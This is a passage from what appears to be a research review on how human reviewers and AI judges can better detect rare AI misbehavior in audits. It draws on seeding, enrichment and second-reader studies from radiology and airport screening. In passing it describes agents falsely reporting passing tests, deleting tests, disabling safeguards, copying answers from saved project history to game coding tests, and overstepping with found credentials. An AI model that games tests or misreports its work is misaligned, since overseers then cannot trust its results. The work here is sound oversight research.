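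The seeds changed where participants looked first. When most seeds contained an O, participants looked more often at Qs, which resemble Os, for roughly the first 12 looks. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeds mainly steer attention toward things that resemble the seeds. They don't rule out that seeds also make people search longer, since "absent" answers were slower in their other three experiments.

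The last experiment, with 81 participants, tested whether the seeds worked without feedback. The hit rate for the commonly seeded letter rose from 71% to 79%, and the benefit did not differ significantly between people who received feedback on the seeds and those who didn't. For the rarely seeded letter, only the group with feedback improved. Becker and colleagues suggest that feedback ensures people notice the seeds. Without feedback, people miss about 30% of the seeds, and missed seeds can't make targets seem more common.

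They recommend feedback partly because the group that received it was more accurate overall. But that comparison includes the control block, in which neither group had feedback, so the groups may have differed in ability. Seeds can also work without feedback, which is the more useful result for an auditor because withholding feedback keeps reviewers from learning which cases were planted.

False alarms were so rare in all four experiments that Becker and colleagues could not calculate d′ or the criterion. They think seeds probably improved discriminability, because people found more targets without making more false alarms. But a shift in the criterion could have produced nearly the same results. In the standard model, a shift large enough to lift the hit rate from 68% to 76% would raise a false alarm rate of 1% to only about 1.8%, or about one extra false alarm per person in a block with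 120 empty displays. The eye-tracking data are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed.

Targets in these experiments were also far more common than misbehavior is in most AI conversations, even before the team added seeds. Even with the seeds, people still missed about a quarter of the targets.

### The cost when targets are hard to recognize

A letter T is easy to recognize once someone looks at it. Chen and Howe tested seeds with targets that were harder to tell from the background, and found that seeding clearly increased false alarms. They wanted to know whether breast screening programs could use seeds in place of double screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements.

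Having one person read each image instead of two frees half of the reading time. Chen and Howe filled that time with catch trials, extra images that always contain a target and come with feedback. These raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. They told the observers, mostly students, that the extra images were there to make targets more common, because a real program could not deceive its radiologists. Reviewers then checked the ordinary images that an observer had flagged.

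In the first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably produced a higher hit rate than double screening (odds of about 9 to 1), but probably also a higher false alarm rate (6 to 1). In the second, the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumors. Catch trials again probably raised the hit rate, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double screening. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

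The study is small, with 14 first-stage observers in each experiment. It also compared two complete procedures that differed in their rules for reviewing flagged images as well as in the catch trials, so we can't tell how much the catch trials alone contributed. Still, the results suggest that people may become readier to report targets even when they know that someone has raised the prevalence artificially. Auditors may therefore be able to tell reviewers about seeds without losing the benefit.

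Extra false alarms are easier to accept in an audit than in breast screening, but they still take time to check. If one conversation in 100 is bad and reviewers wrongly flag 20% of the rest, 10,000 conversations produce 1,980 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take 165 hours.

### Known items on a labeling platform

The strongest field evidence comes from workers who label data for AI systems. Epping and colleagues ran their second study on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. As in the earlier blood-cell experiments, the 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work without feedback, 20% of them blasts. The remaining third were known items, mixed in at random. Workers learned the right answer after judging each known item, and only these items counted toward the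 prizes.

Blasts made up 20% of the known items for some workers and 50% for others. In the 20% group, individual workers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in their ordinary work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. In the 50% group, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Both groups had the same ordinary work, so the mix of known items must have caused the difference, even though the share of blasts across all the images rose only from 20% to 30%.

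Prizes may have strengthened the effect. Workers could win only by doing well on known items and could not tell in advance which those were, so they had reason to judge every cell as though it came from the known set. The study had no group without known items, so it can't show whether a known set with 20% blasts is better or worse than none, but such a set clearly didn't prevent a high miss rate. An organization that checks its reviewers with a realistic mix of known cases, and tells them the answers, shouldn't expect those checks to counteract the low-prevalence effect.

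Half of the workers answered yes or no, and the other half used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. Individually, workers in the two groups missed about the same share of blasts. The groups differed when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers for each image. With known items at 20%, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, and the average of nine probabilities missed considerably fewer. A worker who says 45% and a worker who says 2% would both answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but their probabilities affect the average differently.

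Known items also make it possible to correct the probabilities afterward. The correction, called recalibration, turns a stated probability p into an adjusted one, f(p), using

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

where α makes answers more or less extreme and β moves them all up or down. Epping and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the right answers to the known items, first for each worker and then for the combined answers.

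Correcting each worker's answers separately raised individual misses to 58%. This was probably because blasts were uncommon, so the correct probability for a doubtful cell was often below 50%, and any cell below 50% counted as healthy. The averages of the workers' answers were also too low, since about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Correcting the averages moved many of these images above 50%. The group then missed only about 9% of the blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells.

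The team trained image classifiers on the various sets of labels, and the classifiers largely reproduced the labels' errors. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% group missed 24% of the blasts, slightly fewer than the labels had missed. If human labels of AI transcripts have the same weakness, an AI judge trained on them could also miss too many cases.

An auditor could copy this method by asking reviewers for probabilities and planting known harmless transcripts alongside the seeds. The correction would have to account for the difference in prevalence. A transcript that has a 50% chance of being bad in a set where half are bad has only about a 1% chance in a stream where one in 100 is bad.

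### False feedback

An easier way to make people report more targets is to tell them that they are missing too many. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tried this with untrained participants, who searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass added. After each block, two groups read invented figures. One group read that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. The other read that they were missing about 16.5%. A third group read no figures.

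Participants who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback. They also made more false alarms, and d′ didn't differ significantly between the groups. Praise had no measurable effect on misses or false alarms. The criticized group took longer to answer "absent", although its members later rated their effort and motivation lowest.

In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues also told participants that they were making too many false alarms, to try to reduce both kinds of error. Compared with a group that received no feedback, these participants made more false alarms and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. Each group had 20 people, which may have been too few to detect a modest reduction in misses, but the results give no sign that false criticism makes people better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

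Motivating people without deceiving them had mixed results. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a letter search but not in the mammogram search. Reading a passage that stressed the medical importance of the work reduced misses on mammograms, with no significant rise in false alarms. These experiments also had only 20 people per group, and the participants had less reason to care about the task than a professional would.

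False feedback would be a poor choice for an audit because reviewers who discovered the deception might stop trusting any of the auditors' figures. Seeds let auditors give honest feedback about misses. If reviewers found 35 of 50 seeds, the auditors can tell them that they missed 30% of the seeds.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used seeds widely for years. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. The system also records each screener's hit rate. At many airports, European rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

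Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. The researchers had 51 of the airport's screeners rate the realism of a sample of 600 images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some of these, the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had projected one into a bag.

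Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the recorded hit rate of 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must still have caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so unrealistic images could have raised the rate by at most about six points. The choice of threats could cause a larger error, because a real attacker may hide a bomb better than any in the image library. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who find more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

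The evidence that projection helps screeners find real threats is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at others, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt it may differ in other ways, and performance data from the system are often secret. Projected threats are also much rarer than the seeds in the laboratory experiments. Donnelly and colleagues mention a study of working screeners in which projected threats appeared in 4% of images, a rate at which laboratory observers still miss many targets.

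### Making seeds from AI transcripts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on seeding AI transcripts for human reviewers. Evidence from image screening can suggest how to do it, but not how much it would help.

The most realistic seeds are confirmed cases from earlier audits. But they are all cases that somebody found, so they probably include too few subtle ones, and reviewers will tend to do better on them than on new cases. Reviewers may also remember well-known incidents.

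Auditors can also make a model misbehave, for example by telling it to exaggerate its success on a coding task. This can supply as many seeds as they need, including kinds that are rare in real traffic, but the misbehavior may be more blatant than the spontaneous kind, or the task may look artificial. Editing a real transcript keeps the setting authentic but can leave contradictions. If an agent honestly reported two failing tests and an auditor changes the report to say that everything passed, the user's next message may still ask about the two failures. An attentive reviewer will notice the mismatch, much as a baggage screener notices when a gun added to an X-ray image passes through a shoe.

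Auditors can test whether seeds are realistic by mixing them with confirmed real cases and asking experienced reviewers to pick them out. If reviewers can do so reliably, the seeds need more work. Auditors should also plant harmless transcripts made by the same methods. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to flag anything that looks edited or staged, and score well on seeds without getting better at recognizing misbehavior. Evans and colleagues took a similar precaution by planting 50 healthy mammograms along with the 50 cancers. Planted harmless cases also give an estimate of the false alarm rate.

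Reviewers learn to recognize even good seeds when they are reused. They tell each other about the cases they missed, and a small set of seeds soon becomes familiar. Auditors can slow this down by retiring each seed after use and withholding the answers until a batch is finished.

Seeds can't cover kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of. In the letter searches, people became no better at finding a target that never appeared as a seed, and the eye tracking suggests why. A reviewer who keeps seeing seeded cases of deleted tests may start every session by checking for them, which would help catch deleted tests but probably not an agent that switches off a safeguard. It is unclear whether this habit would make the reviewer worse at noticing other things, since the small decline for the unseeded letter could easily have been due to chance.

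### How many seeds to plant

The number of seeds needed to raise prevalence from p to a target level q is

seeds per real transcript = (q − p) / (1 − q)

Raising the share of positives from 1% to 10% takes one seed for every ten real transcripts, or 1,000 for a queue of 10,000. Raising it to 50% takes 9,800 and almost doubles the reading. With long transcripts, seeding on the scale of the laboratory experiments is therefore practical only for small samples.

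Seeds could also keep prevalence steady from one audit to the next. If real misbehavior falls from 5% to 0.5%, an auditor can add about 470 seeds to 10,000 transcripts to bring prevalence back to 5%. Reviewers should then have less reason to change their criterion, and the trend would be easier to trust. The seeds would have to include the same kinds of misbehavior as before, in similar proportions.

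Measuring the hit rate takes fewer seeds. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 real conversations and 50 seeds, and a second look removes all false alarms. They find 105 cases, of which 35 are seeds. The auditor planted the seeds, so they are not evidence of how often the AI misbehaves. Removing them leaves 70 real cases, a found rate of 0.7%. The reviewers found 35 of the 50 seeds, so the estimated hit rate is 70%, and dividing 0.7% by 0.70 gives a corrected rate of 1%.

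The hit rate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 seeds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%, and the corrected rate depends on where in that range the true value lies:

| Seeds planted | Seeds found | 95% interval for the hit rate | Corrected rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 0.82% to 1.46% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | 0.87% to 1.24% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% | 0.92% to 1.11% |

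The last column leaves out the chance variation in the 70 real finds. Including it widens the range for 50 seeds to roughly 0.74% to 1.34%. With 200 seeds, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the real finds, so planting more seeds would do little to reduce it.

The measured hit rate applies to the queue that contained the seeds. If the seeds made reviewers more alert, that helped them find the real cases too, so the correction still works. But applying the same 70% to an earlier audit without seeds would be wrong, because reviewers may have found a smaller share of the cases in that audit. For the same reason, uncorrected rates of misbehavior can rise when an organization starts using seeds, even if its AI systems behave no worse.

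All of these intervals assume that the seeds are as hard to find as the real cases. If reviewers find 70% of the seeds but only half of the real cases, the 70 real cases they found are out of 140, and the true rate is 1.4%. That is outside the table's range for 50 seeds, and planting 200 seeds of the same type would only narrow the range around the wrong estimate. An average detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of misbehavior. Fifty seeds spread over 20 kinds give two or three of each, too few to show that reviewers almost never notice one kind.

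## Enriched samples: choosing what reviewers read

Seeds make targets more common by adding known cases to the queue. An auditor can get a similar effect using only real conversations, by having a classifier or AI judge flag suspicious ones and giving reviewers more of those. Misbehavior is more common in this enriched sample than in the whole stream. If the auditor knows each conversation's chance of being included in the sample, they can still use the finds to estimate how common misbehavior is in the whole stream.

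### How the design works

A judge first scores every conversation. The auditor sets a threshold that splits the stream into a flagged part and an unflagged part. Reviewers read all or most of the flagged part and a small random sample of the unflagged part. The auditor then adds up the finds, weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of bad conversations = sum of 1/π over all finds

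where π is the chance that the sample would include that conversation. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If reviewers read one in 49 of the unflagged conversations, each bad one they find counts as 49.

The judge's scores determine what people read, but only the human verdicts enter the estimate, as *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) explains for a similar design. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low, provided every conversation has some chance of selection. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, the audit treats everything the judge missed as harmless.

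Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are bad, and the judge flags 2,000, of which 800 are bad. Reviewers read all 2,000 flagged conversations, where the prevalence is 40%. The other 98,000 contain 200 bad ones, or 0.2%. Reviewers also read a random 2,000 of these and should find about four bad ones, each of which represents 49 bad conversations among the 98,000. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the estimate is 800 + 4 × 49 = 996, close to the true 1,000. With random sampling alone, they would need to read more than 9,000 conversations, instead of 4,000, to get an equally precise estimate.

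All the remaining chance variation comes from the unflagged sample, where one find more or less has a visible effect:

| Bad conversations found among the 2,000 unflagged | Estimated total | Estimated hit rate of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100% |
| 3 | 947 | 84% |
| 4 | 996 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,045 | 77% |
| 8 | 1,192 | 67% |

By chance, the sample could easily contain anywhere from one to eight bad conversations. An auditor who only wants the rate should therefore spend most of the reading time on unflagged conversations. With 4,000 readings, the best split is about 700 flagged and 3,300 unflagged conversations, which cuts the standard error of the total from 98 to 81. But this split yields only about 300 confirmed cases instead of 800, so it is a poor choice for an auditor who wants examples to study.

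### What happens in the unflagged part

Enrichment changes where reviewers make mistakes. In the flagged part, where prevalence is 40%, the low-prevalence effect should largely disappear. In the unflagged part, targets are five times rarer than in the original stream. Enrichment therefore reduces the problem where the judge already works and makes it worse in the only place where an auditor can learn what the judge misses. Improving the judge makes the remaining cases rarer still. If it caught 950 of the 1,000 bad conversations, prevalence in the unflagged part would be about 0.05%.

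Enrichment can still improve the estimate. Suppose reviewers find 93% of the bad conversations in the flagged part and 70% in the unflagged part, the hit rates from the 2005 experiment at 50% and 1% prevalence. If the judge flags 800 of the 1,000 bad conversations, the expected total is 744 + 140 = 884, compared with about 700 for reviewers with a 70% hit rate on a purely random sample. The total is higher because most of the bad conversations are now in the part where reviewers miss fewer of them. If the judge flagged only 200 of the 1,000, the expected total would be 746, hardly better than random sampling.

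Reviewers' misses also make the judge look better than it is. The judge in the example catches 80% of the bad conversations, but with these hit rates the audit would estimate 84%. If reviewers found only half of the bad conversations in the unflagged part, the estimate would be 88%, and if they found none, it would be 100%. A perfect score could therefore mean that the judge is excellent, or that the reviewers had stopped expecting to find bad conversations in the unflagged part and missed any that were there.

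*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges of agents that handle transactions, argues that auditors should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported figure, not just print the two side by side. This is good advice, but the correction will be too small if the people who measured the miss rate also missed cases.

The weights multiply false alarms as well. If reviewers wrongly report four harmless conversations in the unflagged sample, those four add 196 to the total. These errors are easy to fix because a second reader has to check only the few conversations the first one reported.

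### Estimates that rest on a few finds

An estimate of missed targets can depend on only a few finds, as a study of software bugs shows. In *TensorBound*, Li, Sha and Chen (2026) used AI models to screen 7,509 public reports for a certain type of bug, and the models discarded 6,729. Two people then independently read a random 600 of the discarded reports without seeing the models' decisions, and found four that the models should have kept. Scaling up to all the discarded reports gives an estimate of about 45 missed, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111. The models' estimated hit rate was 85%, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

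The team drew the 600 reports as three samples of 200, which contained zero, three and one of the missed reports. Scaled up separately, the samples would have given estimates of 0, 101 and 34 missed reports. The two readers also initially disagreed about eight reports, twice as many as the four they finally labeled as misses. Each changed label would have moved the combined estimate by about 11.

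*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a feature of Alibaba's Qwen app that suggests further edits to a picture. Some suggestions were faulty, such as "remove the hat" when nobody in the picture wore one. For an audit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about 17,250 suggestions from three versions of the system and flagged 435. Experts reviewed all 435 and a random 841 of the rest, about one in twenty, without knowing which version had produced a suggestion or whether Gemini had flagged it. About 30% of the suggestions they reviewed were faulty, compared with an estimated 2.5% overall.

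Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini found 90.7% of the faulty suggestions and that 89.0% of its flags were correct. These percentages imply that the experts found only two faulty suggestions among the 841 cleared ones. Finding three would have lowered the estimated hit rate to about 87%, and finding one would have raised it to 95%. Allowing for chance, the true hit rate could be from roughly 73% to 99%.

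The corrected rates of faulty suggestions were 3.0%, 3.7% and 0.8% for the three versions. If reviewers had found one more faulty suggestion among those cleared for the best version, its rate would have risen by about 0.35 percentage points. The improvement would still be large, but the best version's exact rate is much less certain.

Simple agreement between judge and experts would not have been very informative because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a judge that never flags anything agrees with most expert verdicts when faults are rare. At 2.5% prevalence, it would agree with about 97% of them.

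In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) looked for users mistreating AI models, not for misbehavior by the models. They ran two detectors, a list of word patterns and OpenAI's moderation tool, on about 1.5 million user messages. Together, the detectors flagged 5% of the messages. One of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, with an interval of 5.5% to 30.6%).

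Taken literally, this means the detectors missed nearly 200,000 messages, far more than the roughly 74,000 they flagged. But each of the 29 messages would stand for about 49,000 others, and they were the first 29 of a planned 300, all from the first portion of the data, rather than a random sample. The four cases were attempts to pressure the model into unwanted content or role-play, not insults. Zeng and colleagues conclude only that their detectors miss a substantial amount, which is about as much as the result can support.

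The same study shows why taking the first items on a list is risky. To check an AI judge's labels, the researcher reread the first 22 of 223 messages that only the moderation tool had flagged, and agreed with the judge on all of them. But 23% of those 22 were aimed at the AI, compared with 8% of the full set, so the agreement may not hold for the rest.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* comes closest to a misbehavior audit. The team cut real coding sessions partway through and had one AI model play the user while another continued as the agent. In one scenario, the agent could find a colleague's login credentials in a nearby file. AI judges then decided whether the agent had overstepped. To check each of three judges, one person read ten transcripts without seeing the verdicts: four the judge had flagged, three it had cleared and three borderline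 ones. The team then weighted the results to represent the full set of 300 or 600 transcripts per judge.

All three judges had an estimated hit rate of 100%, but each estimate relied on only three clearly negative transcripts, too few to show how much the judges missed. If 30% of such transcripts had contained misbehavior, a random three would still have contained none about a third of the time. The weighted precision was 100% for two judges and 55% for the third, whose rubric the reader had misapplied. The rates also don't describe ordinary use, because a model steered the sessions toward temptation.

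### Mixing, seeding and score bands

Shuffling both parts into a single queue and hiding the judge's verdicts can help reviewers with the unflagged part. In the worked example, about 804 of the 4,000 conversations would be bad, so reviewers would see a prevalence of 20% throughout. Hiding the verdicts also keeps reviewers from deferring to the judge, as the Greek teachers deferred to marks they thought came from an AI.

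Mixing probably works less well if the judge misses a particular kind of misbehavior. Suppose it catches deleted tests but not lies by omission. Reviewers would see hundreds of deleted tests and only a few lies by omission, and in the letter searches, frequently seeing one target didn't help people find another. Reviewers might also learn to recognize the flagged conversations by their style and read the others less carefully.

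Seeds can fill part of this gap. Bringing the 2,000 unflagged conversations to 10% prevalence would take about 220 seeds. An auditor could measure the reviewers' hit rate with a smaller set. If that rate were 70%, each real find in the unflagged sample would represent 70 conversations instead of 49. The seeds should resemble the cases that the judge misses, so the auditor could run candidates through the judge and keep only those it doesn't flag.

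An auditor can also use the judge's scores to divide the stream into more than two groups. Suppose the 98,000 unflagged conversations consist of 8,000 with middling scores, 150 of them bad, and 90,000 with low scores, 50 of them bad. Reviewers read 1,000 from each group. In the middle group, about 1.9% of conversations are bad, and each bad one that reviewers find represents only eight. The standard error of the estimated total falls by about a quarter. The number of bad conversations in the lowest group is still hard to estimate, because each one found there represents 90, and more than half the time the sample contains none.

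Items with middling classifier scores can include many real cases. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in 31,132 add-on packages for AI agents and reported that 26.1% had one. That figure leaves out packages with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. When experts reviewed 50 of those, they found flaws in 22 and none in 19, and disagreed on the other nine. Counting every uncertain package as flawed would raise the rate to 29.9%. Counting only 44% of them, the share the experts confirmed, would give about 27.8%.

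*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) combined score bands with separate estimates for flagged and unflagged items to work out how many of about 5 million Texas police crash reports mentioned a pregnant person. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. Without seeing the model's scores, people checked a sample of the flagged reports that included extra cases from the range where the model was unsure. The model also read about 500,000 reports that the keyword search had not flagged. The final estimate was 5,467, about 130 more than the model had confirmed.

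They corrected for the model's errors only within the flagged reports, most of which were real cases, because false alarms could have outnumbered real cases across all 5 million reports. But among the reports without keywords, people read only those the model classified as positive or borderline, so the estimate could not include cases that both the keywords and the model missed.

Rafe and Das also kept 152 reports in their human-checked sample even though they might still contain names or addresses. Longer reports were more likely to contain such details and had more information about pregnancy, so dropping the 152 would have distorted the measured error rates. An auditor who removes the longest or most private AI conversations after drawing a sample could distort error rates in the same way.

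Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, based on its views and a risk score, instead of using bands. It adds a small constant to the score so that no item has a zero chance. Dobi and colleagues report that using the score raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas. In a simulation with a prevalence of 0.5%, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favored high-scoring items much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Rule-breaking items with low scores then rarely entered the sample, and each one that did had a very large weight.

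### Finding unusual actions first

These designs work poorly when the judge scores an entire kind of misbehavior low because nobody has described it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from coding tests, where some agents looked through a project's saved history and copied the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 classified one such action as a routine step in an investigation, and identified the problem only after the researchers showed it a report describing the trick.

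The tool Hodoscope breaks agent runs into single actions, has a model summarize each in general terms, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then compares groups, such as different AI models taking the same test, without classifying actions as good or bad. Reviewers first see actions that are common in one group and rare in the others, with near-duplicates spread out.

In three sets of agent runs, the first confirmed misbehavior appeared on average at positions 1, 4 and 3 in Hodoscope's order. In random order, it appeared at about positions 6, 91 and 29, so the tool cut the reading needed to find it by a factor of 6 to 23. Hodoscope also exposed a previously unknown flaw in the coding test Commit0, which let agents recover the original code. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

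Reviewers who see a suspicious action among the first few should spend less time expecting nothing. However, Zhong and colleagues measured the positions with automatic rules that recognized the misbehavior, so the figures don't measure how often a person would notice it. The tool also needs a comparison group, and it works less well when every group misbehaves equally often. Misbehavior that happens in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster. In the three tests, the misbehavior made up at least about 1% of the actions, a far higher rate than that of the rarest chat misbehavior.

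An auditor can't estimate a misbehavior rate by reviewing actions in Hodoscope's order, because it favors unusual actions and doesn't give each one a known chance of selection. The auditor could use Hodoscope to find kinds of misbehavior to look for, add them to the judge's rubric, and then estimate the rate from a new weighted sample. Better descriptions don't always improve a judge, though. When the researchers added six examples from Hodoscope to the judges' instructions, two weaker models became better at separating cheating from honest runs, but GPT-5.4-mini became worse.

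### The cost of getting used to common targets

Reviewers who get used to enriched queues may start to flag doubtful conversations that they would pass in a random sample. Similarly, workers in a study by Epping and colleagues raised more false alarms when half of their known items were positive.

Weighting magnifies the effect of false alarms in the unflagged sample. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the harmless conversations in that sample of 2,000 as misbehavior, there would be about 20 false alarms. Each would count as 49, adding 980 to the estimated total and nearly doubling it. A second reader should therefore check every find from the unflagged sample before the auditor applies the weights.

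Auditors also can't use reviewers' hit rate from the enriched queue to correct an audit of a random sample, where reviewers may miss a larger share of the targets. Zhang and colleagues argue that the hit rate they measured for an AI checker on a specially built test set remains meaningful for real traffic. Their argument doesn't apply to people, because people's standards can shift with prevalence.

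## Shifts, second readers, incentives and instructions

Seeding and enrichment change how often reviewers encounter a target. Other countermeasures leave the stream alone and change who reviews it, for how long, or with what reward or instructions. Researchers have tried most of these on images, and a few with working professionals.

### Short shifts

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), airport screeners who review X-ray images of cabin baggage should normally stop after 20 minutes of continuous reviewing and spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, where detection often declined after 15 to 20 minutes, but her source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert.

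A break can restore attention that has faded during a session. It doesn't make targets more common, so a rested screener still has the same reasons to stop searching early and to demand strong evidence before reporting a target.

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports the hour-long experiment with airport screeners described in Buser's thesis, which tested the effect of breaks. The 71 screeners inspected simulated baggage in two sessions a few weeks apart. Half of the images contained a threat in one session and one in eight in the other. One group took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Both groups missed more threats when threats were rarer. Breaks had no measurable effect on hits or false alarms, and neither group got worse over the hour. However, the screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress,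 which could matter over months of work.

Airport records suggest that pace matters more than time alone. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analyzed how well screeners detected projected threats in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Detection stayed level when screeners worked slowly. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the hit rate of screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their miss rate roughly doubled.

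Buser and her co-authors then ran a four-month field study at another airport. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Projected threats appeared in roughly 2% of the images, and the two groups found almost the same share of them (85.5% and 85.7%). In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners were working fast, as they were for about 15% of the images. But these sessions averaged 35 minutes, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and the airport often needed them elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't show how a compulsory hour would affect performance.

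The largest study of real, rare targets is *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), which followed 360 experts in England's breast screening programme as they read mammograms from about 1.07 million women. Roughly 1% of the women had a cancer that emerged at screening or within three years. The experts chose when to take breaks. The share of cancers they found did not change detectably over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours.

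The result is consistent with a modest decline. The estimated odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. If that factor stays constant, the odds after 200 cases could be between 21% lower and 3% higher. An earlier Norwegian study found a 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases, though it could not count missed cancers, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

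The English experts did recall fewer women for further tests as a session went on, from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, and they read faster. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that time on task has much the same effect as rarity, making readers stop searching sooner and require more evidence before recalling someone. In England the experts missed few additional cancers as a result, perhaps because they recalled so many women at the start that nearly all those they stopped recalling were healthy. A break of 20 minutes or more partly restored the recall rate. Breaks might therefore make an auditor slightly more willing to flag doubtful transcripts, but these data provide no evidence that the auditor would find more real cases.

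A strict 20-minute limit would also work badly for long transcripts. A coding transcript that takes more than three hours to read would need about ten sittings, and after a break the reader may have forgotten the early step that makes a later claim false. The case for avoiding hourly quotas is stronger, since the airport declines appeared when people worked fast.

### A second reader

Researchers disagree about what one of the main laboratory tests of second readers found. In that test, one of the 2007 baggage experiments by Wolfe's team, two people searched together. Becker and colleagues cite it as a failure to reduce the low-prevalence effect, while Kunar and colleagues cite it as a success. Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different comparisons. Two people may find more rare targets than one person does, but still miss a larger share of rare targets than of common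 ones.

The evidence from Kunar's own group is clearer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment with mammograms in which pairs of readers missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers.

The benefit of a second reader depends on whether the two readers miss different cases. If each misses 30% and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of cases will get past both. But a reader with a conservative criterion is most likely to miss the least obvious cases, and a colleague who also expects to find nothing will tend to miss the same ones. *Errors in visual search* reports that people in laboratory searches missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but missed hard-to-see targets more consistently. A second reader is therefore most useful for catching obvious cases that the first reader happened to miss.

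Suppose that 100 conversations are bad, half of them blatantly and half subtly. Each reader misses 5% of the blatant cases and 55% of the subtle ones, which averages 30%:

| | All cases equally hard | Half blatant, half subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each reader | 70 | 70 |
| Found by both readers | 49 | 55 |
| Found by at least one reader | 91 | 85 |
| Total estimated from the overlap | 100 | 89 |

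The last row uses a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. If the readers work independently, the second reader should find the same share of the first reader's cases as of all cases. The estimated total is therefore the product of the two counts divided by the number of cases both readers found. When both readers tend to miss the same subtle cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low, though it is still closer to the truth than either reader's count.

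The audit gets these gains only if it keeps cases that just one reader flagged, at least until someone has examined them. A majority vote can discard such cases. Keeping them also keeps both readers' false alarms, so a third person has to settle the disagreements.

In the English screening program, two experts independently read every woman's mammograms, but both face the same low prevalence. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used data from a trial in which some pairs of experts read each batch in opposite orders. If one expert read a woman's mammograms late in a session, the other read them early, so fatigue was less likely to affect both readings. Reversing the order had no effect on the results, and it can't help with rarity because cancers are equally rare in either order.

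Giving each reader a different target may work better. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite research by Menneer and others in which people missed fewer rare targets when each observer searched for one type than when one observer searched for all of them. For an audit, one reviewer could look only for false claims of success and another only for weakened safeguards. Each would have a clearer idea of what to look for, but covering 20 kinds of misbehavior would take 20 readings of every transcript, which is practical only for a small sample.

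Software can also serve as a second reader by marking suspicious areas. Kunar and colleagues report that such marks reduce the low-prevalence effect when they are accurate, but that people rely on them too much and miss more cancers when the software is wrong. An auditor can limit this over-reliance by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI judge's.

### Paying more for rare finds

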